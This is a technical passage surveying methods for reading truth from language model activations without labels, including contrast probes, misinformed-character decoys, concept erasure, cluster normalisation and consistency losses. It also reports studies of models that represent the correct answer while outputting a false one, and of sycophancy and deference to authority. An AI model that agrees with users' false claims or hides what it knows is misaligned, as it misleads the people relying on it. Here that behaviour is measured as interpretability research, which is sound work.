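Zou and colleagues report that telling the models to be more truthful did not raise their accuracy. Subtraction can therefore raise accuracy where a prompt does not, though the recomputed version takes more than three times the computation. The gap between the fixed direction and the recomputed difference also fits the algebra above. A fixed direction keeps mainly what is common to all inputs, while a recomputed difference keeps the term L(K₁ − K₂)k, which depends on the answer.

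Because the test is made of misconceptions, these gains show movement away from popular error. A direction that meant "avoid whatever most people would say" would also produce them, but it would lower accuracy on ordinary questions. Zou and colleagues report that accuracy on standard benchmarks also rose during fine-tuning, which counts against this explanation, at least for the fine-tuned version.

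It is also unclear how much the change of instruction mattered. In another experiment, Zou and colleagues asked the models to consider the truthfulness of question-and-answer pairs, without contrasting honest and dishonest instructions, and took the principal component of the differences between pairs. Classifying the TruthfulQA options along that direction gave 55.0–58.9% accuracy on the smaller model and 49.6–54.2% on the larger one, depending on the examples used to find it. These results are roughly as good as those from the best contrast, or better. The researchers used labelled examples, sometimes only a handful, to choose the layer and determine which end of the direction meant "true". All of these models were chat models, not base models.

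### Misinformed characters as decoys

The remaining procedure uses misinformed characters only to catch bad probes. The user starts with several candidate probes, obtained by any method, and asks the same questions with different speakers, including at least one who is badly misinformed. If a probe's result for a question changes with the speaker, the probe tracks the speaker rather than the facts, so the user discards it. The user doesn't need to know the correct answers or which speaker is misinformed, as long as the speakers disagree.

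The correct answer to "Does cracking your knuckles a lot cause arthritis?" is no, but the popular answer is yes. Suppose there are three error-free probes, and the speakers are a rheumatologist who knows the correct answer and an uncle who doesn't.

| What the probe tracks | Verdict when the rheumatologist speaks | Verdict when the uncle speaks | Decoy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | No | No | Passes |
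| The speaker's belief | No | Yes | Rejected |
| Popular belief | Yes | Yes | Passes |

The test rejects the probe that tracks the speaker's belief, as intended. But it cannot reject the probe for popular belief. What most people think about knuckle cracking is the same whether a rheumatologist or an uncle is talking, so that probe gives the same wrong answer both times. A probe that counted the letters in the question would also pass, because its output doesn't depend on the speaker either.

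Better decoys would help only to a limited extent. The user could invent a speaker from a country where everyone knows that knuckle cracking is harmless. That would expose a probe that tracks the opinions of the people around the speaker. It probably would not expose a probe that tracks what people in the real world commonly believe, because there is no reason to expect a feature learned from a vast amount of ordinary text to change when a prompt mentions an imaginary country.

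The test can also reject the wrong probe if the user counts every change of verdict. Suppose that in a set of 100 questions the uncle shares the popular misconception on 10, the rheumatologist shares none, and they agree on the other 90. An error-free probe for the speaker's belief changes its verdict on 10 questions. A truth probe that makes random errors on 12% of questions, independently for each speaker, changes on

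2 × 0.12 × 0.88 ≈ 21%

of them, and looks twice as bad. On the 10 disputed questions alone, the truth probe changes about twice and the other probe ten times. The user should therefore count changes only where the model's own answers differ between the two speakers, which is possible without knowing who is right.

Two sets of experiments measure what this test depends on, namely whether probes follow the speaker, though neither uses it to filter probes.

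### Alice and the companies

In the first, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla a character, Alice, whose opinion the model had to infer. The prompt contained three examples in which Alice chose between two topics for a short text. In the ordinary version she was always right. In the changed version she correctly identified an album but gave the wrong topic for two companies, and the prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who wanted to avoid the word "company". A fourth text followed without Alice's opinion. Half of these test texts were about companies.

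The probes were accurate on all topics with the ordinary prompt. With the changed prompt, almost half of the 50 CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but still did well on other topics. The shortcut and k-means mostly gave the correct topic, although a plot of the activations showed separate groups for Alice's answers as well as for the correct ones.

This is weaker evidence than it appears that CCS can find a character's belief, because the prompt left the model little to infer. It stated outright that Alice would avoid the word "company" in the next example. Each half of the contrast pair also ended with a statement that Alice says a particular answer, such as "Choice 1". If she does say "Choice 1", that statement is true even if Choice 1 is the wrong answer about the text. A probe that gave her answers might therefore have found the truth about what Alice says rather than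 her belief about the text, and the prompt's wording makes it impossible to tell which.

Farquhar and colleagues also found the effect in only one of the three models they tested. On T5-11B, the CCS probes mostly learned whether a text was about a company. On T5-FLAN-XXL, the probes stayed accurate with both prompts.

The failed replication by Laurito and colleagues used three other models. With the changed prompt, most of their CCS probes on Mistral-7B were highly accurate and a few were close to chance. None consistently matched Alice's answers about companies, and the shortcut was correct on every text.

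Alice did affect what the models said, however. The table shows their zero-shot accuracy with the ordinary and the changed prompt.

| Model | Companies, ordinary | Companies, changed | Other topics, ordinary | Other topics, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 39% | 98% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 17% | 98% | 53% |
| Phi-2 | 98% | 39% | 94% | 90% |

On Mistral-7B, the model's answers followed the misinformed character much of the time, while most label-free probes continued to give the correct topic. The failed replication is therefore fairly good support for the idea that a probe can find the correct answer despite what the speaker believes. These probes would have passed a decoy test, and the pass would have been informative because the character did influence the model's answers.

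Laurito and colleagues think size is the most likely reason for the different outcome, since Chinchilla is ten times as large as Mistral-7B and may represent Alice's opinion more clearly. If they are right, the problem would get worse as models improve. But the two models also differ in architecture and training data, and comparing them gives only weak evidence for a trend.

### Models that err when Bob is mentioned

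In the other set of experiments, Mallen and colleagues trained the errors into the models instead of relying on the models to play a part. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets, which produced 96 models. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and systematically wrong when it contained Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, and he judges a review to be positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words.

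In the main experiment, Mallen and colleagues used labels to train a probe to predict the correct answers from the activations in Alice's contexts, then applied it unchanged in Bob's. The probe should continue to give the correct answers there if it had learned the facts, but start giving Bob's answers if it had learned what the model was about to output.

They report the share of a gap that each probe recovers:

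(AUROC of the probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in his contexts, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. In the harder version of the experiment, the probe was trained on only Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The floor averaged 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe 0.79, so the best probe recovered about three-quarters of the gap between floor and ceiling. The table compares it with the label-free methods.

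| Method | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones | All questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% | |
| CCS | 66% | 54% | 15% |
| Principal-component shortcut | 66% | 54% | 36% |

The labelled probe, trained on correct labels in Bob's contexts, did almost as well on his hard questions as the same kind of probe did on Alice's, with an AUROC of 0.862 against 0.867. This is strong evidence that these models carried information about the correct answer even when they were about to output Bob's mistake.

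When Bob was speaking, probes on middle layers tended to keep giving the correct answer, while some on later layers switched to Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe performed nearly as well as it did at its best layer.

The last column of the table bears most directly on label-free elicitation. A user without labels would naturally train CCS and the shortcut on all the available data, Alice's and Bob's together. Doing so cut the share recovered by CCS from 54% to 15%. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". The better figures depended on outside knowledge that Alice's easy questions were the ones to train on.

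When CCS and the shortcut worked well in Alice's contexts, they usually worked well in Bob's too, whereas labelled probes with equally good scores for Alice sometimes failed for Bob. A user could therefore put more trust in a good score from CCS or the shortcut, although they achieved good scores less often.

Wording made a large difference here, as it did with Professor Smith. On Mistral-7B, Mallen and colleagues tried ending every prompt with the question "Is the statement factually correct?" When the text before this question varied, the shortcut trained on all questions recovered 67% of the gap, compared with 35% for the standard prompt. It recovered none of the gap when the varied prompts lacked this shared ending. Asking plainly about facts seems to help label-free methods more than any of the characters does.

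Mallen and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, and the result poses a problem for the decoy test. They trained probes to predict Bob's wrong answers in his contexts and applied them in Alice's. The probes did not simply switch to Alice's answers, even though the model's output did. Mallen and colleagues interpret the two experiments together as evidence that the model represents knowledge independently of the speaker. But if Bob's mistaken rule remains readable in Alice's contexts, a probe for that rule can also give the same result whoever is speaking. A probe's stability across speakers therefore does not distinguish the facts from an error that the model always represents, and a common misconception is likely to be such an error.

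The same study tried a way to spot untrustworthy answers without deciding which answers are right. Mallen and colleagues recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, described their usual pattern statistically, and flagged questions whose outputs departed from it. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. It was less accurate on the datasets where the models had not properly learned Bob's errors, which suggests that it responded to more than his name. A popular misconception would be harder to catch this way, because the model may process it like any other common claim.

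These experiments are easier than practice in other ways. Each model learned only two characters, and the difference between them came from light fine-tuning at the end of training. Mallen and colleagues doubt that ordinary models keep every character's knowledge available all the time. They think it implausible, for example, that in most contexts a model represents what Jennifer Aniston knows. Common misconceptions, by contrast, appear throughout a model's original training text under every kind of name, so the user has no context like Alice's that is known to be free of them.

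One of the 12 datasets comes close to a popular misconception. It asks whether a city is the capital of its region, and Bob answers yes if it is the region's largest city, a mistake many people make about New York. The models had trouble learning Bob's rule. In the harder version of the experiment, the floor on this dataset was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, and the probes recovered between −93% and −843% of that small gap. Mallen and colleagues treat these figures as noise.

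## Removing belief or salience directions

If popular belief lies along some direction in a model's activations, a user could find that direction and delete it before looking for truth. CCS or the principal-component shortcut could then no longer return it, however prominent it had been. This approach requires a way to locate popular belief and delete it without removing the model's representation of truth. Unlike a contrast between characters, it doesn't require a speaker who is free of the misconception.

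### Projection

Projection is the simplest way to delete a direction. Let v be the direction to remove, written as a list of numbers with length 1. (In earlier sections v stood for the direction of truth, which is t here.) Each activation a becomes

a − (v·a)v.

The dot product v·a, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, measures how far a extends along v. The formula subtracts that multiple of v from a. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (3, 1), v·a is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, so the formula subtracts 2.6v = (1.56, 2.08) and leaves (1.44, −1.08). This sets every activation's component along v to zero and leaves anything at right angles to v unchanged.

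To find v, the user needs the popular answers to a set of questions, which a survey could supply. The user then labels each half of a contrast pair by whether it gives the popular answer. The average activation of the halves that do, minus the average of the halves that don't, is a candidate for v after scaling to length 1.

The model's predictions might replace the survey. The user could ask the model "Would most people say that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach?" and label the halves by its answers. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) finds directions for validity and plausibility in a similar way, grouping examples by the model's predicted labels instead of the correct ones.

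The activations should probably still come from the plain question. "Most people think the seeds grow" is itself true or false, so a direction that separates correct from incorrect statements of this kind may be largely the truth direction. Projecting it out could remove the information the user is looking for.

Both approaches bring back a mild form of supervision. What people believe is much easier to establish than the truth about a hard question, and annotators who share a common misconception can report it without corrupting the data. But the user has to name the confound in advance. Removing the direction for popular belief doesn't remove the views of experts or of a political party, which would need separate labels. There is also no common opinion about a new proof or an unfamiliar piece of code, so the user would have to fit the direction v on familiar questions and hope that it generalizes.

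### Least-squares concept erasure

Projection can change the activations more than necessary. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derived least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), the smallest edit that prevents linear classifiers from using the activations to predict a concept. After the edit, no linear classifier can predict the concept with a lower expected loss than one that always makes the same guess, under any convex loss, including the standard ones for training classifiers. They prove that this is equivalent to the average activation being the same for every value of the concept. For popular belief, the halves with the popular answer and the halves with the unpopular answer must have the same average.

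When the concept has two values and the activations vary in every direction, the LEACE formula reduces to

a − [β·(a − μ) ÷ β·s] s.

Here μ is the average activation and s is the covariance of the activations with the label, which points along the difference between the two groups' averages. β contains the weights of an ordinary least-squares regression that predicts the label from the activation. LEACE uses this regression to set how much of s to subtract, so it accounts for other features that vary with s, whereas projecting out s would use only the activation's position along s. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that removing a single direction is a special case of LEACE for activations that average zero and have equal variance in every direction.

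LEACE also accepts percentages as labels, so a user could erase the share of people who believe a claim. The guarantee then covers only squared error. With either type of label, it doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, which may still recover the concept. This gap matters less for CCS and the shortcut because both are linear.

In one test, Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, as it processed short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at predicting each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and a measure of how differently it treated men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they trained a new profession classifier on the erased activations, the measure rose to 0.158. Label-free elicitation would also train a new probe after erasure, so 0.158 is the more relevant figure.

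### When the two directions overlap

Deleting popular belief also deletes part of truth if the two directions are not at right angles. Suppose t has length 1 and the cosine of the angle between t and v is 0.8. Then v·t = 0.8, and projection turns t into t − 0.8v, whose length is

√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6.

Variance goes with the square of length, so truth keeps 0.6² = 36% of its variance.

| Cosine between truth and popularity | Length of truth left | Variance of truth left |
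|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 36% |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 10% |

This loss is the same on every question and never reverses an answer. A probe trained on correct labels could compensate with larger weights, unless the remaining signal was too weak to distinguish from noise. A label-free method is affected more because it favours features with high variance. At a cosine of 0.8, truth keeps only 36% of its original variance, so any other feature that reverses within a pair and has more variance than that would now rank above it.

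The user could protect truth by deleting only the part of v at right angles to t, but would need to know t already. At the same cosine, the deletion would leave popular belief with 0.8 of its length and 64% of its variance.

The cosine may not have a single value. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions depend heavily on the layer and the type of task, and also change with the instructions in the prompt. The plain cosine can also mislead. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared probes trained on different kinds of true and false statements. The cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data, while a version that gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more explained 98%. Two fitted probes with a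 cosine of 0.8 might therefore have much more or much less in common than the table suggests.

### When the two answers usually agree

Removing popular belief can also remove some of the truth feature, even if their directions are at right angles, because the popular answer is usually correct. In the earlier set of 100 questions, the popular answer is correct on 90, so the correlation between truth and popularity is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Suppose a user estimates the popularity direction by taking the average of the halves with the popular answer and subtracting the average of the halves with the unpopular one. If both features have length 1, this difference contains truth and popularity in the ratio 0.8 to 1, so removing it removes part of each.

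With no noise, LEACE removes popularity completely in this example and subtracts 0.8 times popularity from truth.

| Half of the pair | Share of all halves | Truth feature before | Truth feature after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and popular | 45% | 1 | 0.2 |
| True and unpopular | 5% | 1 | 1.8 |
| False and popular | 5% | −1 | −1.8 |
| False and unpopular | 45% | −1 | −0.2 |

The variance again falls to 36% of its original value, since 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 1.8² = 0.36. But here the values shrink only on the 90 questions where truth and popularity agree, and they grow on the 10 disputed questions. Every value still has the correct sign.

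When the features are noisy, erasure can greatly reduce overall accuracy. If each feature carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, reading the truth feature gives the right answer 98% of the time before erasure. Afterwards, the remaining feature is right on about 62% of the agreed questions and over 99% of the disputed ones, or 66% overall. Erasure would therefore look very harmful on an ordinary benchmark, even though the probe is very accurate on the disputed questions, which are the ones that matter here.

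The example also shows how weak the LEACE guarantee can be. Even after an erasure that fully meets it, sorting the halves by the sign of the remaining value would match the popular answer 90% of the time. The two groups' averages are equal only because a few large values cancel many small ones. Equal averages prevent a classifier trained with a convex loss from separating the groups, but accuracy and ranking don't depend on the size of the values. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about AUROC, which would be 0.81 here for telling popular answers from unpopular ones. A probe that finds truth has to agree with popular opinion on these 90 questions, so no erasure could remove all information about popularity without also removing truth.

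Erasure also damages correlated information in real models. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to remove gender stereotypes about professions while keeping factual information, such as the fact that a waitress is a woman. This is quite a close analogue of removing popular belief while keeping truth. They measured how much a one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype score, or in its factual score, multiplied the model's odds of continuing with "he" instead of "she". A value of 1 means no effect. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

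| Method | Effect of stereotype | Effect of fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Spectral attribute removal, an orthogonal projection | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE, their own method | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods removed most of the stereotype's influence but also weakened the influence of fact. On Llama 2 7B, LEACE did less harm, cutting the factual effect from 15.71 to 12.14, and SPLICE raised it. SPLICE preserves the covariance between the activations and a second set of labels, here the factual scores. For a user trying to find truth, those labels would be the right answers, so SPLICE can't be used this way without supervision.

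Holstege and colleagues also prove that the choice among these methods doesn't affect a new linear classifier trained with labels and without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The choice does affect label-free probes, because they depend on variance. In the 100-question example, projecting out the difference between the averages would leave a feature with 22% of truth's original variance, while LEACE would leave one with 36%.

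### Removing deference to a source or a user

Recent experiments on removing belief directions mostly concern sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, and the related tendency to defer to authority. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a wrong answer to trivia questions and attributed it either to a "verified source" or to a user claiming to be an expert. In seven of the eight models they tested, attributing the wrong answer to the verified source overturned 45% to 88% of the answers the model had otherwise gotten right.

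They found a direction for each kind of endorsement by subtracting the average activation without the endorsement from the average with it. They then used projection to remove each direction while the model ran. The table shows the change in how often Qwen3.5-27B gave the wrong answer, in percentage points. The last row is a control, in which they removed a direction for the model's usual assistant character.

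| Direction removed | Wrong answer from a source | Wrong answer from a user |
|---|---|---|
| Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| Assistant | 0.0 | −0.4 |

Projection can remove most of an unwanted influence. Removing a related authority direction caused no detectable loss on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, although these had only 300 and 200 items. But the effect depended on who had endorsed the answer, so removing a model's deference to sources would leave most of its deference to users. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) similarly concludes that agreeing with a user's false claim and flattering the user are separate behaviours.

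The procedure failed on some models. On Gemma-4, the authority direction tracked whether an endorsement was present but did not reliably control whether the model followed it. On OLMo-2, removing the assistant direction reduced deference to the source about as much as removing the source direction did, so Kumar and Chopra draw no causal conclusion from that model.

Even a direction that matters may account for only part of a behaviour. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) compared a model's activations under an instruction that made it more sycophantic and under an opposite one. Replacing only the component along the sycophancy direction removed about 30% of the instruction's effect. Replacing everything except that component removed 49%, and replacing the whole activation removed 81%. Truth also seems to be spread across many directions. After Ying and colleagues projected out four directions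 that separated true from false statements in every domain they tested, they still found others that worked within a single domain. If popular belief has one direction for health myths and another for history, removing an average of the two would leave much of it in place.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found evidence from twelve models that the same attention heads detect a false statement and drive the model to agree with it. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token to another. Two features can pass through one head along different directions, so this overlap does not determine the cosine between them. But it suggests that switching off whole heads to remove sycophancy could also make the model worse at detecting false statements. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) notes that a head that carries the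 user's opinion may also have other functions, so the paper also checks accuracy on questions with no stated opinion.

Popular belief would be harder to remove than any of these. Researchers can write the same prompt with and without an endorsement, but no prompt removes a belief that the model learned from its whole training text. Kumar and Chopra also needed correct answers to construct the wrong endorsements, and they chose the layers and strengths that changed behaviour most. None of these studies removed popular belief and then searched for truth without labels.

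### Removing whatever is most prominent

A user who doesn't know what the confound is could delete the most prominent feature by projecting out the top principal component of the differences within pairs, then use the next component. This requires no labels, but it deletes truth whenever truth is the top component, and the user can't tell when that is without labels.

In the idealised case from the beginning, the belief feature is 10% longer than the truth feature and the two agree on 90 of 100 questions. The second component's scores are only about ±0.04 on the 90 agreed questions but about ±2.96 on the 10 disputed ones, where the sign always matches the true answer. The user could work out which end of the component is the true one, because the popular answers to the disputed questions are all on the false side.

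This second component has only 11% of the variance of the first. In a real model, the second component would probably reflect something unrelated to either truth or popularity.

### Cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues designed cluster normalisation to remove distractors that nobody has identified or labelled. It replaces the usual subtraction of group averages. The procedure is:

1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair.
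2. Group these averages with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that works out the number of clusters for itself.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the average of the "Yes" halves from each of them and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the "No" halves.
4. Train CCS or the shortcut on the normalised activations.

The reason this works is easiest to see with "Banana" and "Shed". With truth now written as t, the activations in that example were

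c + La + Wb + LWd + LSt,

where L marks the half of the pair, W the planted word and S the sentiment of the review, while c is the content and a, b and d are directions. The two halves have opposite values of L, so averaging them cancels every term that contains L and leaves c + Wb. Truth disappears from the average, but the planted word does not, and the clusters can therefore separate "Banana" from "Shed".

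Within the "Banana" cluster, W is always 1, so every "positive" half contains the same a + b + d. Subtracting the cluster's average removes all three, including the combination direction d, which misled the probes in the original experiment. LSt remains because the cluster contains both favourable and unfavourable reviews.

The table shows accuracy on Mistral-7B with the ordinary normalisation and with clusters. The misconceptions are the claims from CommonClaim under the plain prompt.

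| Experiment | CCS, ordinary | CCS, clusters | Shortcut, ordinary | Shortcut, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words added | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's opinion added | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% |
| Misconceptions | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% |

The improvement on random words closes more than half of the gap to a probe trained on correct labels. The test is fair because Laurito and colleagues used clusters only for training and normalised the test data in the ordinary way. The probe therefore works on new examples that belong to none of the original clusters.

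Alice's stated opinion appears in both halves of a pair, so averaging doesn't remove it either. CCS gained 21 percentage points, but the shortcut gained only one. Results from five other models were broadly similar, with a smaller benefit for Alice's opinion than for random words. The exception was Phi-2, whose probes did worse with clusters in the Alice experiment.

Cluster normalisation has since failed in a more realistic setting. Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a school mathematics problem with two proposed solutions and asked whether the first was more correct. They then added the sentence "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the number from a randomly chosen solution. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve either CCS or the shortcut.

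This is a little surprising, since the professor's answer is the same in both halves of a pair, just as Alice's opinion was. One possible explanation is that Alice's opinion was always one of two words, which creates two obvious clusters, while the professor gives a different number for each problem. Useful clusters would have to reflect which solution that number matches, but the averages may vary much more with the content of the problem. Canavan and colleagues don't test this explanation.

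### Can clusters detect popularity?

Cluster normalisation probably cannot remove popular belief, even in principle. This is an inference from the algebra, and Laurito and colleagues did not test it directly. Let T be the true answer and B the popular one, and suppose the activations contain L(Tt + Bp), where t is the direction of truth, p is the direction of popular belief, and L changes sign between the two halves of a pair. A claim's popularity then reverses between the halves just as its truth does, so averaging the pair cancels both.

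Laurito and colleagues average each pair before clustering so that the clusters don't depend on truth and normalising within them can't remove it. The averaging also keeps the clusters from depending on popular belief, so normalising doesn't remove that either.

However, the model may already represent the popular answer by the end of the question, before it reaches "Yes" or "No", and a trace of that answer could remain in both halves. If the trace were strong enough, the clusters would separate questions whose popular answer is "yes" from those whose popular answer is "no". Every "Yes" half in the first cluster would then give the popular answer, so subtracting the average of those halves would remove popularity.

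But if truth and popularity agreed on 90% of the questions, the subtraction would also remove an average truth value of 0.8, leaving the same 0.2 and 1.8 as LEACE before any rescaling. The model might also have represented the true answer by that point, in which case subtracting the cluster averages could remove information about truth. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the averages contain no information about knowledge. They think this holds in practice but needs more investigation.

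The lack of any gain on misconceptions fits this argument but does not prove it. Laurito and colleagues instead attribute the result to CommonClaim having no distracting features to remove. Here too, overall accuracy is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Clustering might still help the user find, without labels, a set of questions on which truth and popular belief are likely to disagree. Whether a question concerns a well-known myth is the same for both halves of its pair, so averaging the two halves would preserve this feature. If the model represents it strongly, myths and ordinary questions could fall into separate clusters. Normalising would not remove popular belief from either cluster, since both would still contain questions with a popular "yes" and questions with a popular "no".

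## Consistency constraints beyond negation

CCS uses only the negation constraint, which popular belief satisfies as well as truth does. But truth satisfies many other constraints. For example, whatever follows from a true claim is also true, and rewording a claim doesn't change whether it is true. Some researchers therefore hope that a probe required to satisfy enough of these constraints at once could only track truth. Unlike erasing a known belief direction, this approach doesn't require the user to name the feature that the probe might track instead.

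In a LessWrong post, Kaarel Hänni, writing for a team of six, describes the general idea as searching for concepts by their shape. The user writes down the relations that a concept satisfies, then looks for a feature of the model that fits them. Philosophers sometimes define theoretical terms in a similar way. Given a theory that electrons have charge and cause lightning, they can define "electron" as whatever makes those statements true as often as possible. Hänni expects that some convoluted definitions would also fit very well, and hopes to avoid them by searching only among features that a trained model has learned. That would exclude a rule about the number of letters in a question, but not popular belief, which a model is likely to learn.

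### The laws as loss terms

Let p(A) be a probe's score for statement A, read as a probability. Let [z]₊ = max(z, 0), so that the probe is penalized only when it breaks an inequality. Each law then gives a term to add to the loss.

| Law | Formula | Loss term |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of n answers is true | p(A₁) + … + p(Aₙ) = 1 | (p(A₁) + … + p(Aₙ) − 1)² |
| Conjunction, upper limit | p(A and B) ≤ min(p(A), p(B)) | [p(A and B) − min(p(A), p(B))]₊² |
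| Conjunction, lower limit | p(A and B) ≥ max(0, p(A) + p(B) − 1) | [p(A) + p(B) − 1 − p(A and B)]₊² |
| A implies B | p(A) ≤ p(B) | [p(A) − p(B)]₊² |
| Conditional probability | p(A and B) = p(A given B) × p(B) | (p(A and B) − p(A given B) × p(B))² |
| Paraphrases of one claim | All scores equal | Variance of the scores |

Negation is the n = 2 case of the first row. With three answers, a user could ask whether the Eiffel Tower is under 200 metres tall, between 200 and 400, or over 400. Scores of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 add up to 1.3 instead of 1, which gives a loss of (1.3 − 1)² = 0.09. Hänni suggests starting with sentences about the heights of famous buildings, because a model might misunderstand more ambiguous ones.

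Two statements must overlap if their probabilities sum to more than 1, which sets a lower limit on the probability of their conjunction. If A has a probability of 0.8 and B has a probability of 0.7, p(A and B) is at least 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. It is at most 0.7, because a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts.

The rule for implication assumes the user already knows that A implies B. If not, "A implies B" can be a statement with its own score. A, "A implies B" and "not B" cannot all be true, so their probabilities add up to at most 2. Replacing p(not B) with 1 − p(B) gives

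p(A) + p(A implies B) − 1 ≤ p(B).

This is a graded version of modus ponens, the rule that lets someone who accepts A and "A implies B" conclude B.

Conditional probability is harder to use because the user has to express it in words, perhaps as "Suppose that B. Then A." Hänni points out that ordinary language doesn't clearly distinguish this from "B and A" or "B implies A", and the probabilities can be very different. If B has a probability of 0.1 and "A and B" has a probability of 0.08, then the probability of A given B is 0.8. But if "B implies A" is false only when B is true and A is false, its probability is 0.98. A probe could incur a large loss because the model represents a different meaning of the sentence from the one the user intended.

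A conjunction can also show which end of a probe means "true", because it can't be more likely than either of its parts. If a probe gives 0.9 to A, 0.8 to B and 0.75 to "A and B", reversing it gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25, which breaks this rule. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) uses the logic of conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised.

The paraphrase term comes from EleutherAI. For each claim, the user writes several versions with nearly the same meaning and calculates the variance of the probe's scores across them, then averages the variances over all claims. The term is good at ruling out arbitrary features. For example, a rule based on whether a question has an even number of letters has roughly a one-in-two chance of giving the same answer to a question and its paraphrase, and about a one-in-a-million chance of doing so on all of 20 separate questions. But the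 term doesn't separate what the model knows from what is commonly believed, because a common misconception remains common after rewording.

### A single measure of incoherence

Adding the terms one at a time leaves the user to decide how much weight each deserves and whether the list is complete. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, replace them with one measure. They call a set of scores coherent if some probability distribution over the possible cases would produce all of them. The incoherence of a set of scores q is its distance from the nearest coherent set p:

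incoherence(q) = minimum over coherent p of Σ ℓ(pᵢ, qᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far apart two scores are.

If ℓ is 2(pᵢ − qᵢ)² and the set contains only a statement and its negation, the incoherence equals the consistency term of CCS. For the watermelon pair, with scores of 0.2 and 0.9, the nearest coherent scores are 0.15 and 0.85. The incoherence is 2(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.01, as before, and CCS's averaged prediction is also 0.15.

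Hess and Levine also consider measures based on KL divergence, a standard way to compare probabilities. These penalise the same gap more heavily when the scores are extreme. The penalty for the gap of 0.1 in the watermelon pair is about twice what it would be if both scores were 0.55.

The coherent scores for A, B and "A and B" form a tetrahedron. Its corners are the four possible cases (both true, only A, only B, neither), and its faces are the limits on conjunctions in the table, so any three scores that satisfy those limits are coherent. Larger sets of statements can have many more corners, up to 2ⁿ for n statements, or about a million for 20.

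A theorem by Predd and colleagues, which Hess and Levine build on, gives a good reason to want coherence. If someone's forecasts are incoherent, replacing them with the nearest coherent ones improves their total score whatever turns out to be true, provided "nearest" is measured with the distance that matches the scoring rule. The theorem doesn't guarantee that each forecast gets closer to the truth.

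Hess and Levine propose training probes on several related statements, layers and rewordings at once, with incoherence as the loss. The training would still need something to push the probes toward confident scores, because giving each of three answers a probability of one third is coherent. A KL-based measure might do this by itself. If noise with variance S² affects each probe's total before it is converted to a probability p, the expected incoherence for a claim and its negation is roughly S²p(1 − p)/2. This is 0.125S² at p = 0.5 but only 0.045S² at p = 0.9, so confident scores have a lower loss.

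### The Great Wall of China

Consider three claims:

- A: The Great Wall is visible unaided from the Moon.
- B: The Wall is a few metres wide.
- C: Nothing that narrow is visible unaided from the Moon.

Claims A, B and C cannot all be true, so p(A) + p(B) + p(C) ≤ 2. Suppose a probe that tracks popular belief gives them 0.90, 0.95 and 0.90. The total is 2.75, which is 0.75 over the limit, for a loss of 0.75² ≈ 0.56. Checking each claim against its negation would not reveal the problem, because the same probe could give the negations 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10, so each pair would sum to 1.

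Here popular belief does violate the extra law. But a probe can remove the resulting loss in several ways, and only one of them rejects the myth and keeps the two true claims.

| Change | p(A) | p(B) | p(C) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 2.75 |
| Reject A, the myth | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Reject B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Reject C | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 2 |
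| Lower all three equally | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 2 |

The last row is the nearest coherent set, measured by the sum of squared differences. All three scores are still above 0.5, so a user who reads them as yes-or-no answers gets the same contradiction as before. As the theorem guarantees, the total squared error falls, from about 0.82 to 0.64. But it would fall by the same amount if B or C were the one false claim, so the improvement doesn't show which claim is false.

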